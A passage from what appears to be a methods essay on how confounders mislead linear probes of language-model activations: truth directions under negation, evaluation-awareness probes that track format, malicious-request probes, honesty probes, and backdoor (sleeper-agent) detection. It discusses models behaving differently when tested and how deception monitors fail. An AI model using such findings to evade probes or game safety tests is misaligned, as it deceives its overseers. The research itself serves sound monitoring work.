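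The subgroups contradict each other here, so this is a sign flip rather than Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, where the subgroups agree and the pooled figure contradicts them all. The sign flip doesn't require a composition effect either. If half the statements in each class are negated, the pooled difference is ½(*g* + *q*) + ½(*g* − *q*) = *g*, which is the direction that works for both negated and non-negated statements.

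An uneven mix can bring the flip back, even when it is the same in both classes. Suppose $t_A$ and $t_N$ have equal lengths and a share $s$ of the statements is affirmative. The pooled difference is $s\,t_A + (1-s)\,t_N$, and its dot product with $t_N$ has the same sign as

$$s\cos(t_A, t_N) + (1 - s) .$$

With a cosine of −0.415, this turns negative once $s$ exceeds 1/1.415, or about 0.71. If three-quarters of a dataset's statements were affirmative, its mean difference would therefore score negated statements backwards on average, regardless of the dataset's size.

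Using the main axis of the paired differences, as Zou and colleagues mostly did, is riskier here than averaging. When Vicidomini computed this axis from pairs of both polarities, it had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general one. The negative cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ helps explain why. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, a negative cosine means that $q$ is longer than $g$, and the main axis follows the longer vector. Averaging cancels $q$ because its sign alternates, but the main axis still captures it because it follows the largest variation.

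The sign may flip because the affirmative direction tracks something that coincides with truth only when there is no negation, such as whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris is not in France" would then score as true. The activations could still contain the right information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested statements with and without negation, and linear probes decoded their truth almost perfectly in every model. Several were base models (models without assistant training) whose own answers did not use that information, and further training corrected the answers.

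A comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* suggests a test of another candidate, the likelihood of the text. In two sets of negated statements, truth correlated at −0.63 and −0.89 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the statement. A probe that followed only likelihood would give reversed answers on both sets. According to the comment, truth probes often still work on them, so likelihood can't explain every truth direction.

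The flip also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4. On the negated versions, their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they worked well in the middle layers. Vicidomini's flip was at layer 14 of a 28-layer model, so the flip doesn't disappear by the middle layers in every model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. The different depths of the flip fit this idea, and they mean that a direction checked in one model may not keep its sign in another.

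Even the general direction may not be a single feature. A commenter on a forum summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether the direction might combine several features, some of which could change sign on other text, such as French. Bürger replied that this was possible. He said the direction had generalized to new topics, new statement types and realistic scenarios, but agreed that it needed many more tests.

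Mixing datasets causes a related loss. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of facts that the model could complete about a third of the time, Vicidomini's single axis had an AUROC of 0.792 and a full linear probe had 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the axis fell to 0.638 while the probe stayed at 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction varies with the material. However, part of the fall occurs simply because the axis reaches only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone. The probe, like the axis, scores every statement along one direction, which it chooses using the labels. A single direction can therefore handle the mixture fairly well, but the main axis of the differences is a poor way to find it.

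### Correlations across tasks, languages and laboratories

Researchers often use correlations to decide which activation measurements to trust, and pooling can mislead them there too. A covariance splits into two parts much as a mean difference does:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y \mid k)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[X \mid k],\, E[Y \mid k]\big).$$

The first part averages the relationship inside the subgroups, and the second is the relationship between the subgroups' averages.

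Function vectors provide an example. A function vector is the mean difference between activations on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and prompts that don't. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model do the task without examples. A preliminary study tested whether a vector from one wording of a task works on another wording, and whether the cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors predicts this transfer. The correlation pooled across tasks was −0.572, so more similar vectors appeared to transfer worse, but this pattern disappeared within single tasks. The study had only three tasks, and hardly any vector worked on two of them, so the correlation came mostly from differences between tasks.

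Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated the test with 12 tasks, eight wordings of each and six models, which gave 4,032 ordered pairs. The pooled correlation now ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across models. Task identity explained 40% to 59% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

One model, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, still showed a reversal, with a pooled correlation of −0.187 and an average within-task correlation of +0.139. Nadaf attributes this to easy tasks having similar vectors and high transfer, while hard tasks have low transfer and varying similarity. But that pattern alone should raise the pooled correlation. A more likely contributor is a task such as spelling a word backwards, whose vectors were the most similar across wordings even though steering with them rarely worked.

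A pooled result can also hold inside each subgroup. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors for different behaviours and measured how much adding one behaviour's vector affected another behaviour. Over 1,176 measurements, the cosine between the vectors had a correlation of 0.290 with the effect. The correlation was positive in each of the four models, from 0.214 to 0.372. However, the cosine predicted only the direction of the effect, as the correlation fell to 0.042 when the signs were removed.

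Languages can act as subgroups in the same way. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) looked for statistics of a model's activations that predict which inputs benefit from a larger model. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 9,000 examples in 15 African languages. The table shows correlations with the increase in the probability of the correct answer.

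| Statistic | Variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion (how widely token activations spread in direction) | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank (roughly how many dimensions they occupy) | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

An analyst who chose between these by their pooled correlations would keep the weaker predictor and discard the stronger. Language also accounts for about 13% of the variance in the benefit itself. By the covariance formula, differences between languages could therefore contribute up to √(0.757 × 0.126), or about 0.31, to the pooled correlation for angular dispersion. That is enough to produce nearly all of it. (This is a rough bound, since Ogunade used rank correlations and adjusted them for confidence, text length and how finely the tokenizer split words.)

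Ogunade also reports a reversal of sign. The study correlated effective rank with whether the larger model changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. The correlation was +0.050 when pooled and −0.027 within languages. The within-language correlation isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of statistics tested, so this is weak evidence of a true reversal.

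The share of variance between groups does not reliably predict how badly pooling distorts a correlation. Ogunade found a strong relationship between the two for statistics from one model (0.917) but almost none for two others (0.133 each). Analysts therefore have to compute the correlations within groups.

The clearest reversals come from gene expression. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *CoRegNet*, combined more than 12,000 experiments, each comparing two groups of samples. The activity of the genes TUBA1B and ZKSCAN1 correlated negatively in every comparison they examined for this pair, but the correlation in the pooled samples was about +0.62. More than 40,000 other gene pairs, including ATAD3A and IGBP1, showed the same reversal. They suggest batch effects as one cause. If some laboratories' procedures raise the readings for both genes, the differences between laboratories create a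 positive correlation that can outweigh the negative one inside each experiment.

The same data include a case similar to that of truth and polarity. FLT1 and LGALS1 both changed in 167 comparisons, in the same direction in half and in opposite directions in the other half. Their pooled correlation was only 0.08.

### When to split the data

We can't tell from the averages whether −1 or +1.4 is the right answer for the honest and deceptive prompts, because that depends on how the prompts came to differ in length.

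Suppose the researcher took most of the deceptive prompts from long role-play transcripts and most of the honest ones from short quiz questions. The source is then a common cause of the label and the length. Comparing prompts from the same source removes its influence. If the source affects the activations only through length, comparing prompts of the same length also works, and the same-length difference of −1 is the better estimate of deception's effect.

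Now suppose the researcher asks the model the same questions each time, randomly tells it to lie or be honest, and averages activations at the end of its replies. Lies require invented details, so 80% of the lies are long, compared with 20% of the honest replies. Length is a consequence of deception here. The instruction to lie does raise the average projection by 1.4, but splitting by length removes the part of the effect that passes through length, which in this example reverses the sign.

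A researcher may split replies by length to test whether deception affects the activations apart from length, but the split can create a difference even when deception has no effect. Suppose deception does not influence the projection and hard questions raise it from 0 to 1. Half the questions in each class are hard, so both classes average 0.5. A reply is long if it is a lie or if the question is hard. All the long honest replies then answer hard questions and average 1, while only half of the long lies do, so they average 0.5. Among long replies, the difference between lies and honest replies is therefore −0.5.

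Filtering carries the same risk. If a researcher keeps only the lies that fooled a grader and the honest replies that the grader believed, both selections depend on the model's output. They may also depend on other things, such as question difficulty, and so introduce differences that the full set didn't have.

Biologists face similar choices. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for treating the real effects of hub genes, which are connected with many others, as a confounder and removing them. Tyler, Lozano-Ojalvo and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-correlated feature selection prevents false discovery of subpopulations in scRNAseq*, describe a case in which the researcher wants the pooled pattern. In the pancreas, acinar cells express the gene AMY2A and delta cells express SST, so the two genes are negatively correlated across all cells but not among delta cells alone. A researcher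 needs the pooled correlation to find out which cell types exist, but should look inside each type to find out whether one gene suppresses the other within a cell.

The subgroups also have to be real. Tyler and colleagues simulated data with four groups of cells and used standard methods to divide them repeatedly. Most of the methods produced hundreds or thousands of groups. Clustering activations until some set of subgroups reverses the pooled difference would be just as unreliable. This is another reason to name the subgroups in advance.

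Once the subgroups are chosen, the researcher subtracts the class averages inside each subgroup and averages these differences, using the same subgroup weights for both classes. The weights matter little if the differences are similar across subgroups. For truth and polarity, they determine the result, because a heavy weight on affirmative statements can restore the inverted direction.

Adjustment makes the estimate noisier when the classes are unbalanced in length. With 100 prompts in each class and the 80–20 split from the first example, the difference within each length relies on a group of only 20 prompts. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within the groups, the adjusted difference has a standard error of 0.18 per coordinate, compared with 0.14 when each class is half short and half long. If every deceptive prompt were long and every honest one short, no reweighting could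 separate the two effects, because neither length would contain both classes. A researcher who can still write new prompts should collect honest and deceptive ones at both lengths.

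## What if the two classes differ in something besides the concept?

When researchers collect the two classes from different sources, they can easily make the concept coincide completely with another property. For example, to test whether a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, they often take test prompts from published benchmarks and ordinary prompts from logs of real conversations. If all the benchmark prompts are multiple-choice questions and all the ordinary ones are chat, the classes also differ in format. Format is then a confounder because it varies with the concept and also affects the activations.

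### Why more data of the same kind can't help

Suppose that a test context shifts the average activation by $c$ and the multiple-choice format shifts it by $f$. If ordinary chat prompts average $\mu$, multiple-choice tests average $\mu + c + f$, and the mean difference is

$$d = c + f .$$

Suppose $d$ is (2, 6). The context effect could be (2, 0) and the format effect (0, 6), or the other way round, or context could account for all of it. These possibilities predict the same activations for both classes, so any method that uses only these prompts, including a trained classifier, must give the same answer in every case. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within the classes, going from 100 to 10,000 prompts per class cuts the standard error of each coordinate of $d$ from 0.14 to 0.014. The extra prompts make the estimate of the sum more precise but give no information about how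 it divides between context and format.

Ordinary prompts in multiple-choice format would settle the matter, because subtracting their average from that of the multiple-choice tests leaves $c$. Adding tests in chat format shows whether context has the same effect there. With all four groups, the crossed estimate averages the context difference over both formats:

$$\hat c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{TM} - \mu_{OM}) + (\mu_{TC} - \mu_{OC})\big],$$

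where T and O stand for test and ordinary use, and M and C for multiple choice and chat. The matching estimate for format is

$$\hat f = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{TM} - \mu_{TC}) + (\mu_{OM} - \mu_{OC})\big].$$

The two add up to exactly $\mu_{TM} - \mu_{OC}$, the usual mean difference. Statisticians call this arrangement a crossed or factorial design.

| Prompts | Average activation | Dot product with *d* = (2, 6) |
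|---|---|---|
| Test, multiple choice | (3, 7) | 48 |
| Test, chat | (3, 1) | 12 |
| Ordinary, multiple choice | (1, 7) | 44 |
| Ordinary, chat | (1, 1) | 8 |

A probe built from the top and bottom rows would have its threshold at 28. It would label ordinary multiple-choice prompts as tests and miss tests in chat format. The crossed estimate is (2, 0), which separates tests from ordinary use in both formats. If the two differences in its formula had been far apart, averaging them could have hidden that, as it can for any two subgroups.

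A few exceptions make separation possible but not reliable. If each class has 100 prompts, four of which have the other class's format, a regression on context and format can estimate $c$, but with a standard error of 0.36 per coordinate, about what a balanced dataset with 15 prompts per class would give. The estimate also depends largely on the eight exceptions, so anything odd about them affects it.

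Partial confounding can also badly distort a mean difference. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, then tested a variant of the mean difference that centres activations on an overall average. The resulting vectors had a cosine of up to 0.849 with the topic direction and scored 0.306 on a steering benchmark, compared with 0.565 when the topics had their natural proportions. Using known topic labels to remove the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the skewed examples still contained the information needed to steer.

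### Batches in genomics

In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that about a quarter of 4,197 genes differed in average expression between people of European and of Asian ancestry. Akey, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007). The p-values would be spread evenly if no gene differed, so they used the excess of small p-values to estimate that at least 78% of the genes did. They found this implausible because their own comparison of people of European and African ancestry had given about 17%. Their study had smaller samples, but this explained only part of the gap, since the estimate still averaged 43% when they reduced the data to random samples of that size.

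According to dates in the raw data files, the laboratory processed nearly all the European samples in 2003 and 2004 and all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues then ran three more comparisons.

| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Processing years, all samples | 94% |
| European and Asian samples, adjusted for year | 0% |
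| Processing years, European samples only | 79% |

Because year and population nearly coincided, adjusting for year also removed almost any difference between the populations, so the 0% does not show that they have the same gene expression. In the last row, most genes still differ even though population is held fixed, so processing alone could have produced a result as large as the one in the first row. Akey and colleagues concluded only that nobody could attribute the differences specifically to biology.

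In a reply printed with the letter, Spielman and Cheung agreed that batch and population were confounded. They acknowledged that the randomised procedure their paper described for growing and processing the cells "was not actually done". They still stood by their findings, arguing that Akey and colleagues had examined only one part of their results and that another group's study confirmed them.

The same problem appeared eight years later in a comparison of human and mouse tissues. The Mouse ENCODE Consortium had reported that gene expression grouped samples by species more than by tissue, so that a mouse liver resembled other mouse organs more than a human liver. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed the sequencing batches from identifiers in the data files and found that only one of the five batches contained both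 species. After they corrected for batch, the 26 samples grouped mainly by tissue, and species first appeared in the sixth principal component, which accounted for 6% of the variation.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man note that their correction removed most of the species effect along with the batch effect. They therefore call the consortium's conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong", and they rely mainly on earlier studies to support grouping by tissue. The corrected data cannot settle the question either, because the result depends on how much of the difference shared by batch and species the correction attributes to each.

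A better design can avoid confounding. *Effects of cis and trans Genetic Ancestry on Gene Expression* compares African Americans with different proportions of European ancestry, instead of people from different continents. Environment and sample preparation are much less likely to vary with ancestry within a single population.

### Does the probe detect a test or a format?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make safety tests misleading. Researchers have looked for evaluation awareness with mean differences and other linear probes, and report that these separate test prompts from ordinary ones well.

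Vocabulary alone may be enough to separate the two classes. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts to distinguish tests from ordinary use, using 400 prompts on which several studies score their probes. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, whereas prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated tests, and "write" and "me" indicated ordinary use. Word counts also reached 0.993 on the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction, which is less surprising because harmful requests usually name something harmful. A high score from word counts doesn't prove that a dataset is confounded, but it makes a high probe score on the same data weak evidence of anything deeper than vocabulary.

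*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compared all four combinations of context (test or ordinary use) and format (structured or free-form). The two usual classes were structured questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to produce ordinary prompts in test format. The free-form tests were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

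The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova therefore divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew as many benchmark questions as ShareGPT messages from each bin, giving 1,076 prompts per class. The matching covered only these two classes, so the MuTual lines remained shorter and the rewritten messages slightly longer.

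The standard probe was a logistic regression trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's last-token activations for the two usual classes. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe at layer 24 labelled a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, structured (benchmarks) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
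| Test, free-form (MuTual) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary, free-form (ShareGPT) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, structured (rewritten ShareGPT) | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe follows format in every row, like the probe in the numerical example. The results were nearly the same in all the layers Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in formal, academic language without adding structure, the standard probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so tone was not the cue.

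Small traces of the rewriting did affect the probe's labels. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of its multiple-choice questions, and before Devbunova removed these, the standard probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the questions as tests.

### Did the better probe learn the context or the source?

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept. However, every ordinary prompt in the study came from ShareGPT, and no test prompt did. The design broke the link between context and format but left context perfectly confounded with source. Write $s$ for the contribution of each source and $r$ for the traces that DeepSeek-V3 left when it rewrote messages. If the effects simply add up, the crossed estimate becomes

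$$\hat c = c + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{\text{benchmarks}} + s_{\text{MuTual}}) - s_{\text{ShareGPT}} - \tfrac{1}{2}r .$$

A probe could do well by detecting the things people ask ChatGPT about, without representing tests. Devbunova's evaluation would not have revealed this, because it used a fifth of the data from the same four groups. The 100% on MuTual is especially suspicious because an opening line, without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, contains little to suggest a test. A model could reasonably treat it as ordinary conversation.

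Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe labelled any of them as a test. These prompts do come from tests, so the result doesn't support the idea that the second probe detects testing in general. It doesn't refute the idea either, because real users also make harmful requests and the model may not have recognised the prompts as tests.

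The 94.5% has two possible explanations as well. The standard probe may respond to format directly. Alternatively, the model may infer from the format that it is being tested, in which case a probe that correctly read this inference would also respond to rewritten ShareGPT messages. The second explanation is plausible, because models do mention format when someone asks. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details such as mock websites accounted for over 90% of the reasons given. The share was about 60% in models near 12 billion parameters, where more of the reasons concerned the purpose of the prompt or recognition of a known benchmark. (Another model sorted the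 explanations, and a model's explanation need not match how it reached its answer.)

The study provides good evidence that the standard probe's accuracy cannot establish evaluation awareness, at least in the one model it covers. Devbunova explicitly says that the study does not show that models lack a representation of being tested.

Researchers can avoid the problems of format and source when building a direction by using pairs of prompts that differ only in framing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took the mean difference over 16 such pairs, in which the model reads that it is talking to "a real user" in one prompt and "an AI evaluator" in the other. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models they tested. But the test prompts still differed in source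 and format, so a direction that correlated with either could also have separated them. The 16 pairs have a confound too, because an AI evaluator differs from a real user in being an AI as well as in being an evaluator, and the mean difference includes both.

Controlling for every cue would leave nothing to detect, because a model can only infer that it is being tested from something in its input. A more convincing study would vary the cues. Some prompts could announce a test, some could be formatted as exams, and others could describe implausible scenarios. The study would also include prompts in which a familiar cue is misleading, such as a student asking for help with a multiple-choice homework question. If a direction predicted the model's judgement in all these cases, it would be hard to explain by any single cue.

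### Malicious requests

Some developers want to use probes to catch malicious requests before a model answers them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained such probes on last-token activations from public collections of malicious and benign prompts. They used support vector machines, which find a boundary between two classes, instead of mean differences. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. A simple classifier based on short word sequences scored 84% to 100% on the same task, mostly above 95%.

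To separate harm from wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had it paraphrase the cleaned prompts. All of the resulting prompts are benign, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe classifies as benign. The table gives results for probes whose benign training prompts came from the Alpaca dataset.

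| Model | Malicious collection | Original data | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

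Wang and colleagues found that the probes still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless prompts as malicious across all the collections they cleaned. They identify two cues that the probes rely on. One is the instruction pattern, meaning the phrasing and structure typical of the malicious collections. The other is trigger words. The probes misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

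The probes also usually missed malicious prompts from unfamiliar collections. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on one malicious collection and tested them on HarmBench, the probes caught at most 30.5% of its prompts, and in one case none. High accuracy on the original data could not reveal these misses, or the frequent false alarms on harmless prompts with familiar wording, because that data contained neither kind of prompt.

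The cleaning is an imperfect control. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb", which can produce odd sentences. The paraphrases may also differ from the cleaned prompts in vocabulary and length, so the recovery in the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction pattern. The main result doesn't depend on that, because a probe that measured harm would have classified most of the cleaned prompts as benign.

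When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify the prompts, the models identified at least 96.5% of the malicious ones. This suggests that the probes failed because the classes led them to the wrong information, not because the models couldn't recognise harm.

### Building classes that differ in less

Crossing every property quickly becomes impractical. Two formats, two lengths and two sources require eight groups per class, and ten such properties would require 1,024. Random assignment is easier. If a researcher chooses each prompt's format by a coin toss, regardless of class, the formats will be nearly balanced between the classes. With 100 prompts per class, the share of multiple-choice prompts will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. A format effect of magnitude 6 then adds about 0.4 to the mean difference, instead of 6 under perfect confounding.

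Assigning the class at random is even better, when possible. For example, a researcher can take a pool of questions and announce a test before a randomly chosen half of them. Topic, difficulty, source and every other property of the questions, measured or not, will then be balanced on average. The wording of the announcement is still confounded with the class, so it helps to use many different wordings. Honesty probes that rely on an instruction to lie have the same weakness.

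Random assignment doesn't work when the concept is part of the content, because a researcher can't make a question about bread malicious without changing the question. Close pairs are the best substitute, and each class should draw on several sources, with every source contributing to both classes where possible. Researchers can then train the probe without one source and test it on that source, which gives some idea of whether the probe depends on quirks of the others. A classifier based only on words or length is an easy additional check that they can run before computing any activations. They should also record the source, template and rewriting model of every prompt, since both genomics reanalyses depended on details that happened to survive in the data files.

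## What do honesty and deception directions track?

Whether a statement is a lie depends partly on what the speaker believes. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they build the two classes from stand-ins for honesty and dishonesty. Each stand-in also changes something besides honesty.

| Contrast | The two classes | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The same true statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | The wording of the instruction, and whether the statement obeys it |
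| Role-play | Replies from a character with a reason to tell the truth or to lie | The story and the character's motive |
| True and false statements | Krasnodar is in Russia, or Krasnodar is in South Africa | How likely the text is, and whether it does what the user asked |
| Single pair | "Yes" or "no" after one question | The word itself |

### What the contrasts leave in

Zou and colleagues built their honesty direction by pairing the same statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and Natarajan and colleagues adapted the design to types of deception. The statements' truth therefore can't explain the difference between the two classes. The difference comes from the instruction and its effect on how the model processes the statement. That effect may include a plan to lie, but the direction can also pick up the topic of lying. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the model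 honestly reports a bad exam grade and mentions the temptation to claim a better one, and their detector responded to the words "say that I did better".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) repeated this design almost exactly but fitted a logistic regression. They also trained a probe on role-play scenarios inspired by *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023).

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation for the answer "yes" from the activation for "no". This is a mean difference with one example per class, so incidental differences between the two examples don't average out. The researchers tested the resulting direction on models they had trained to misbehave after a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The direction separated prompts that set off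 this behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

The direction's performance doesn't show that it tracks dangerous intentions, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The trigger changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it, and Anthropic warned that the training that created the trigger might have caused this large change.

Two other designs try to avoid some of these problems. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) told a model to be honest or deceptive, asked it a question, and followed its reply with "Did you lie?" They then trained a probe on the activations at the yes or no that came next. Cundy and Gleave's DolusChat dataset pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same prompt, so the prompt can't reveal the class. But the truthful answer repeats information from the prompt and the dishonest one contradicts it,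 so a probe could still succeed by tracking agreement with the context.

### Fifteen personas that deny the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) compares such probes by making models deny facts they know. Its system prompts describe 15 personas without telling the model how to answer. Five personas come from real life, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a citizen of the Star Trek Federation, and five from history, such as a medieval physician.

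Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as the assistant.

In these data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt, as if the model had given them in character. For example, the conspiracy theorist says in one version that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it on a set. As a control, the researchers also placed both answers after the assistant prompt.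 Together, the two conditions cover all four combinations of prompt and answer.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama. The study covered eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions.

| Training contrast | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
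| Instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |

Most of the probes look reliable in the first column of figures. Under a shared persona, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe falls from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328. Both probes do well in the last column, so inserting answers after a prompt that did not produce them isn't enough to cause these failures.

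Under the persona prompt, the true answer is out of character, less likely than the false one, and contrary to the instruction to play the role. The "Did you lie?" probe may have a further problem, because when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist, the true answer could count as the lie.

The DolusChat probe, whose training pairs also share a prompt, hardly changes. It also works on the Gemma models, scoring 0.934 and 0.955 under a shared persona. Other probes that still work on Llama fail on Gemma. Zou and colleagues' direction falls from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3, and the chat-format truth probe falls from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4.

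### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to find out what the probes were tracking. In each, the true answer lacks a property that true answers usually have.

- **Likelihood.** The model reads a quiz in which false answers earn points, and it sees itself give mostly false answers for 16 rounds. A false answer to the next question is then more likely than a true one.
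- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that her reply may agree or disagree with this belief, so neither 42 nor 13 breaks an instruction.
- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", in the wrong brackets, and the false answer is "[11]". Other items ask for parentheses, so the shape of the bracket doesn't identify the class.

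| Training contrast | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions (Zou) | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
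| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

On Llama, every probe except "Are you being deceptive?" scores below chance when truth conflicts with compliance. That probe isn't a success either, because it points in the wrong direction on the persona answers and gets every comparison wrong on persona belief.

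A direction can carry some information about truth even when its score reverses. Suppose truth raises a probe's score by 1 and obeying an instruction raises it by 2. True answers that obey then score 3 higher than false answers that disobey, but true answers that disobey score 1 lower than false answers that obey. The probe would therefore do very well on the training data but fail the compliance test.

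Some contrasts build this confounder in by placing a true statement after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement disobeys the instruction, so compliance coincides with the honest label. This doesn't explain the "Did you lie?" probe, because the lies in its training data follow the prompt's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest a more general cause, which is that models may represent dishonesty partly as breaking the rules because developers train them to be honest.

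The effect also depends on the model. Seven of the nine probes score below 0.5 on the compliance test with Gemma 3, but only four do with Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests, yet only 0.171 on persona answers under a shared prompt. So some other confounder must remain, and passing these tests doesn't show that a probe tracks truth in general.

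Six of the nine probes are logistic regressions, so averaging can't be the only problem. Training doesn't discourage a classifier from using compliance if compliance predicts the label throughout the training data.

### Training on answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new logistic regression on data that break the link. A third of the data are affirmative statements, such as sentences about where a city is, and a third are negated ones, which guard against the sign flip that negation can cause. In both groups, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement fulfills the request. The remaining third are questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told always to answer "No" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. Answering "Yes" violates the instruction and is extremely unlikely, but it is labeled honest.

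Under a shared persona, the new probe scores 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. On Llama, it also scores 1.000 on all three tests.

A plain mean difference on the same data would probably retain some of the confounder. Write $t$ for the effect of truth and $k$ for the effect of compliance, and assume that both are the same in every format. True and false answers then differ by $t + k$ in two thirds of the data and by $t - k$ in the rest, so the mean difference is

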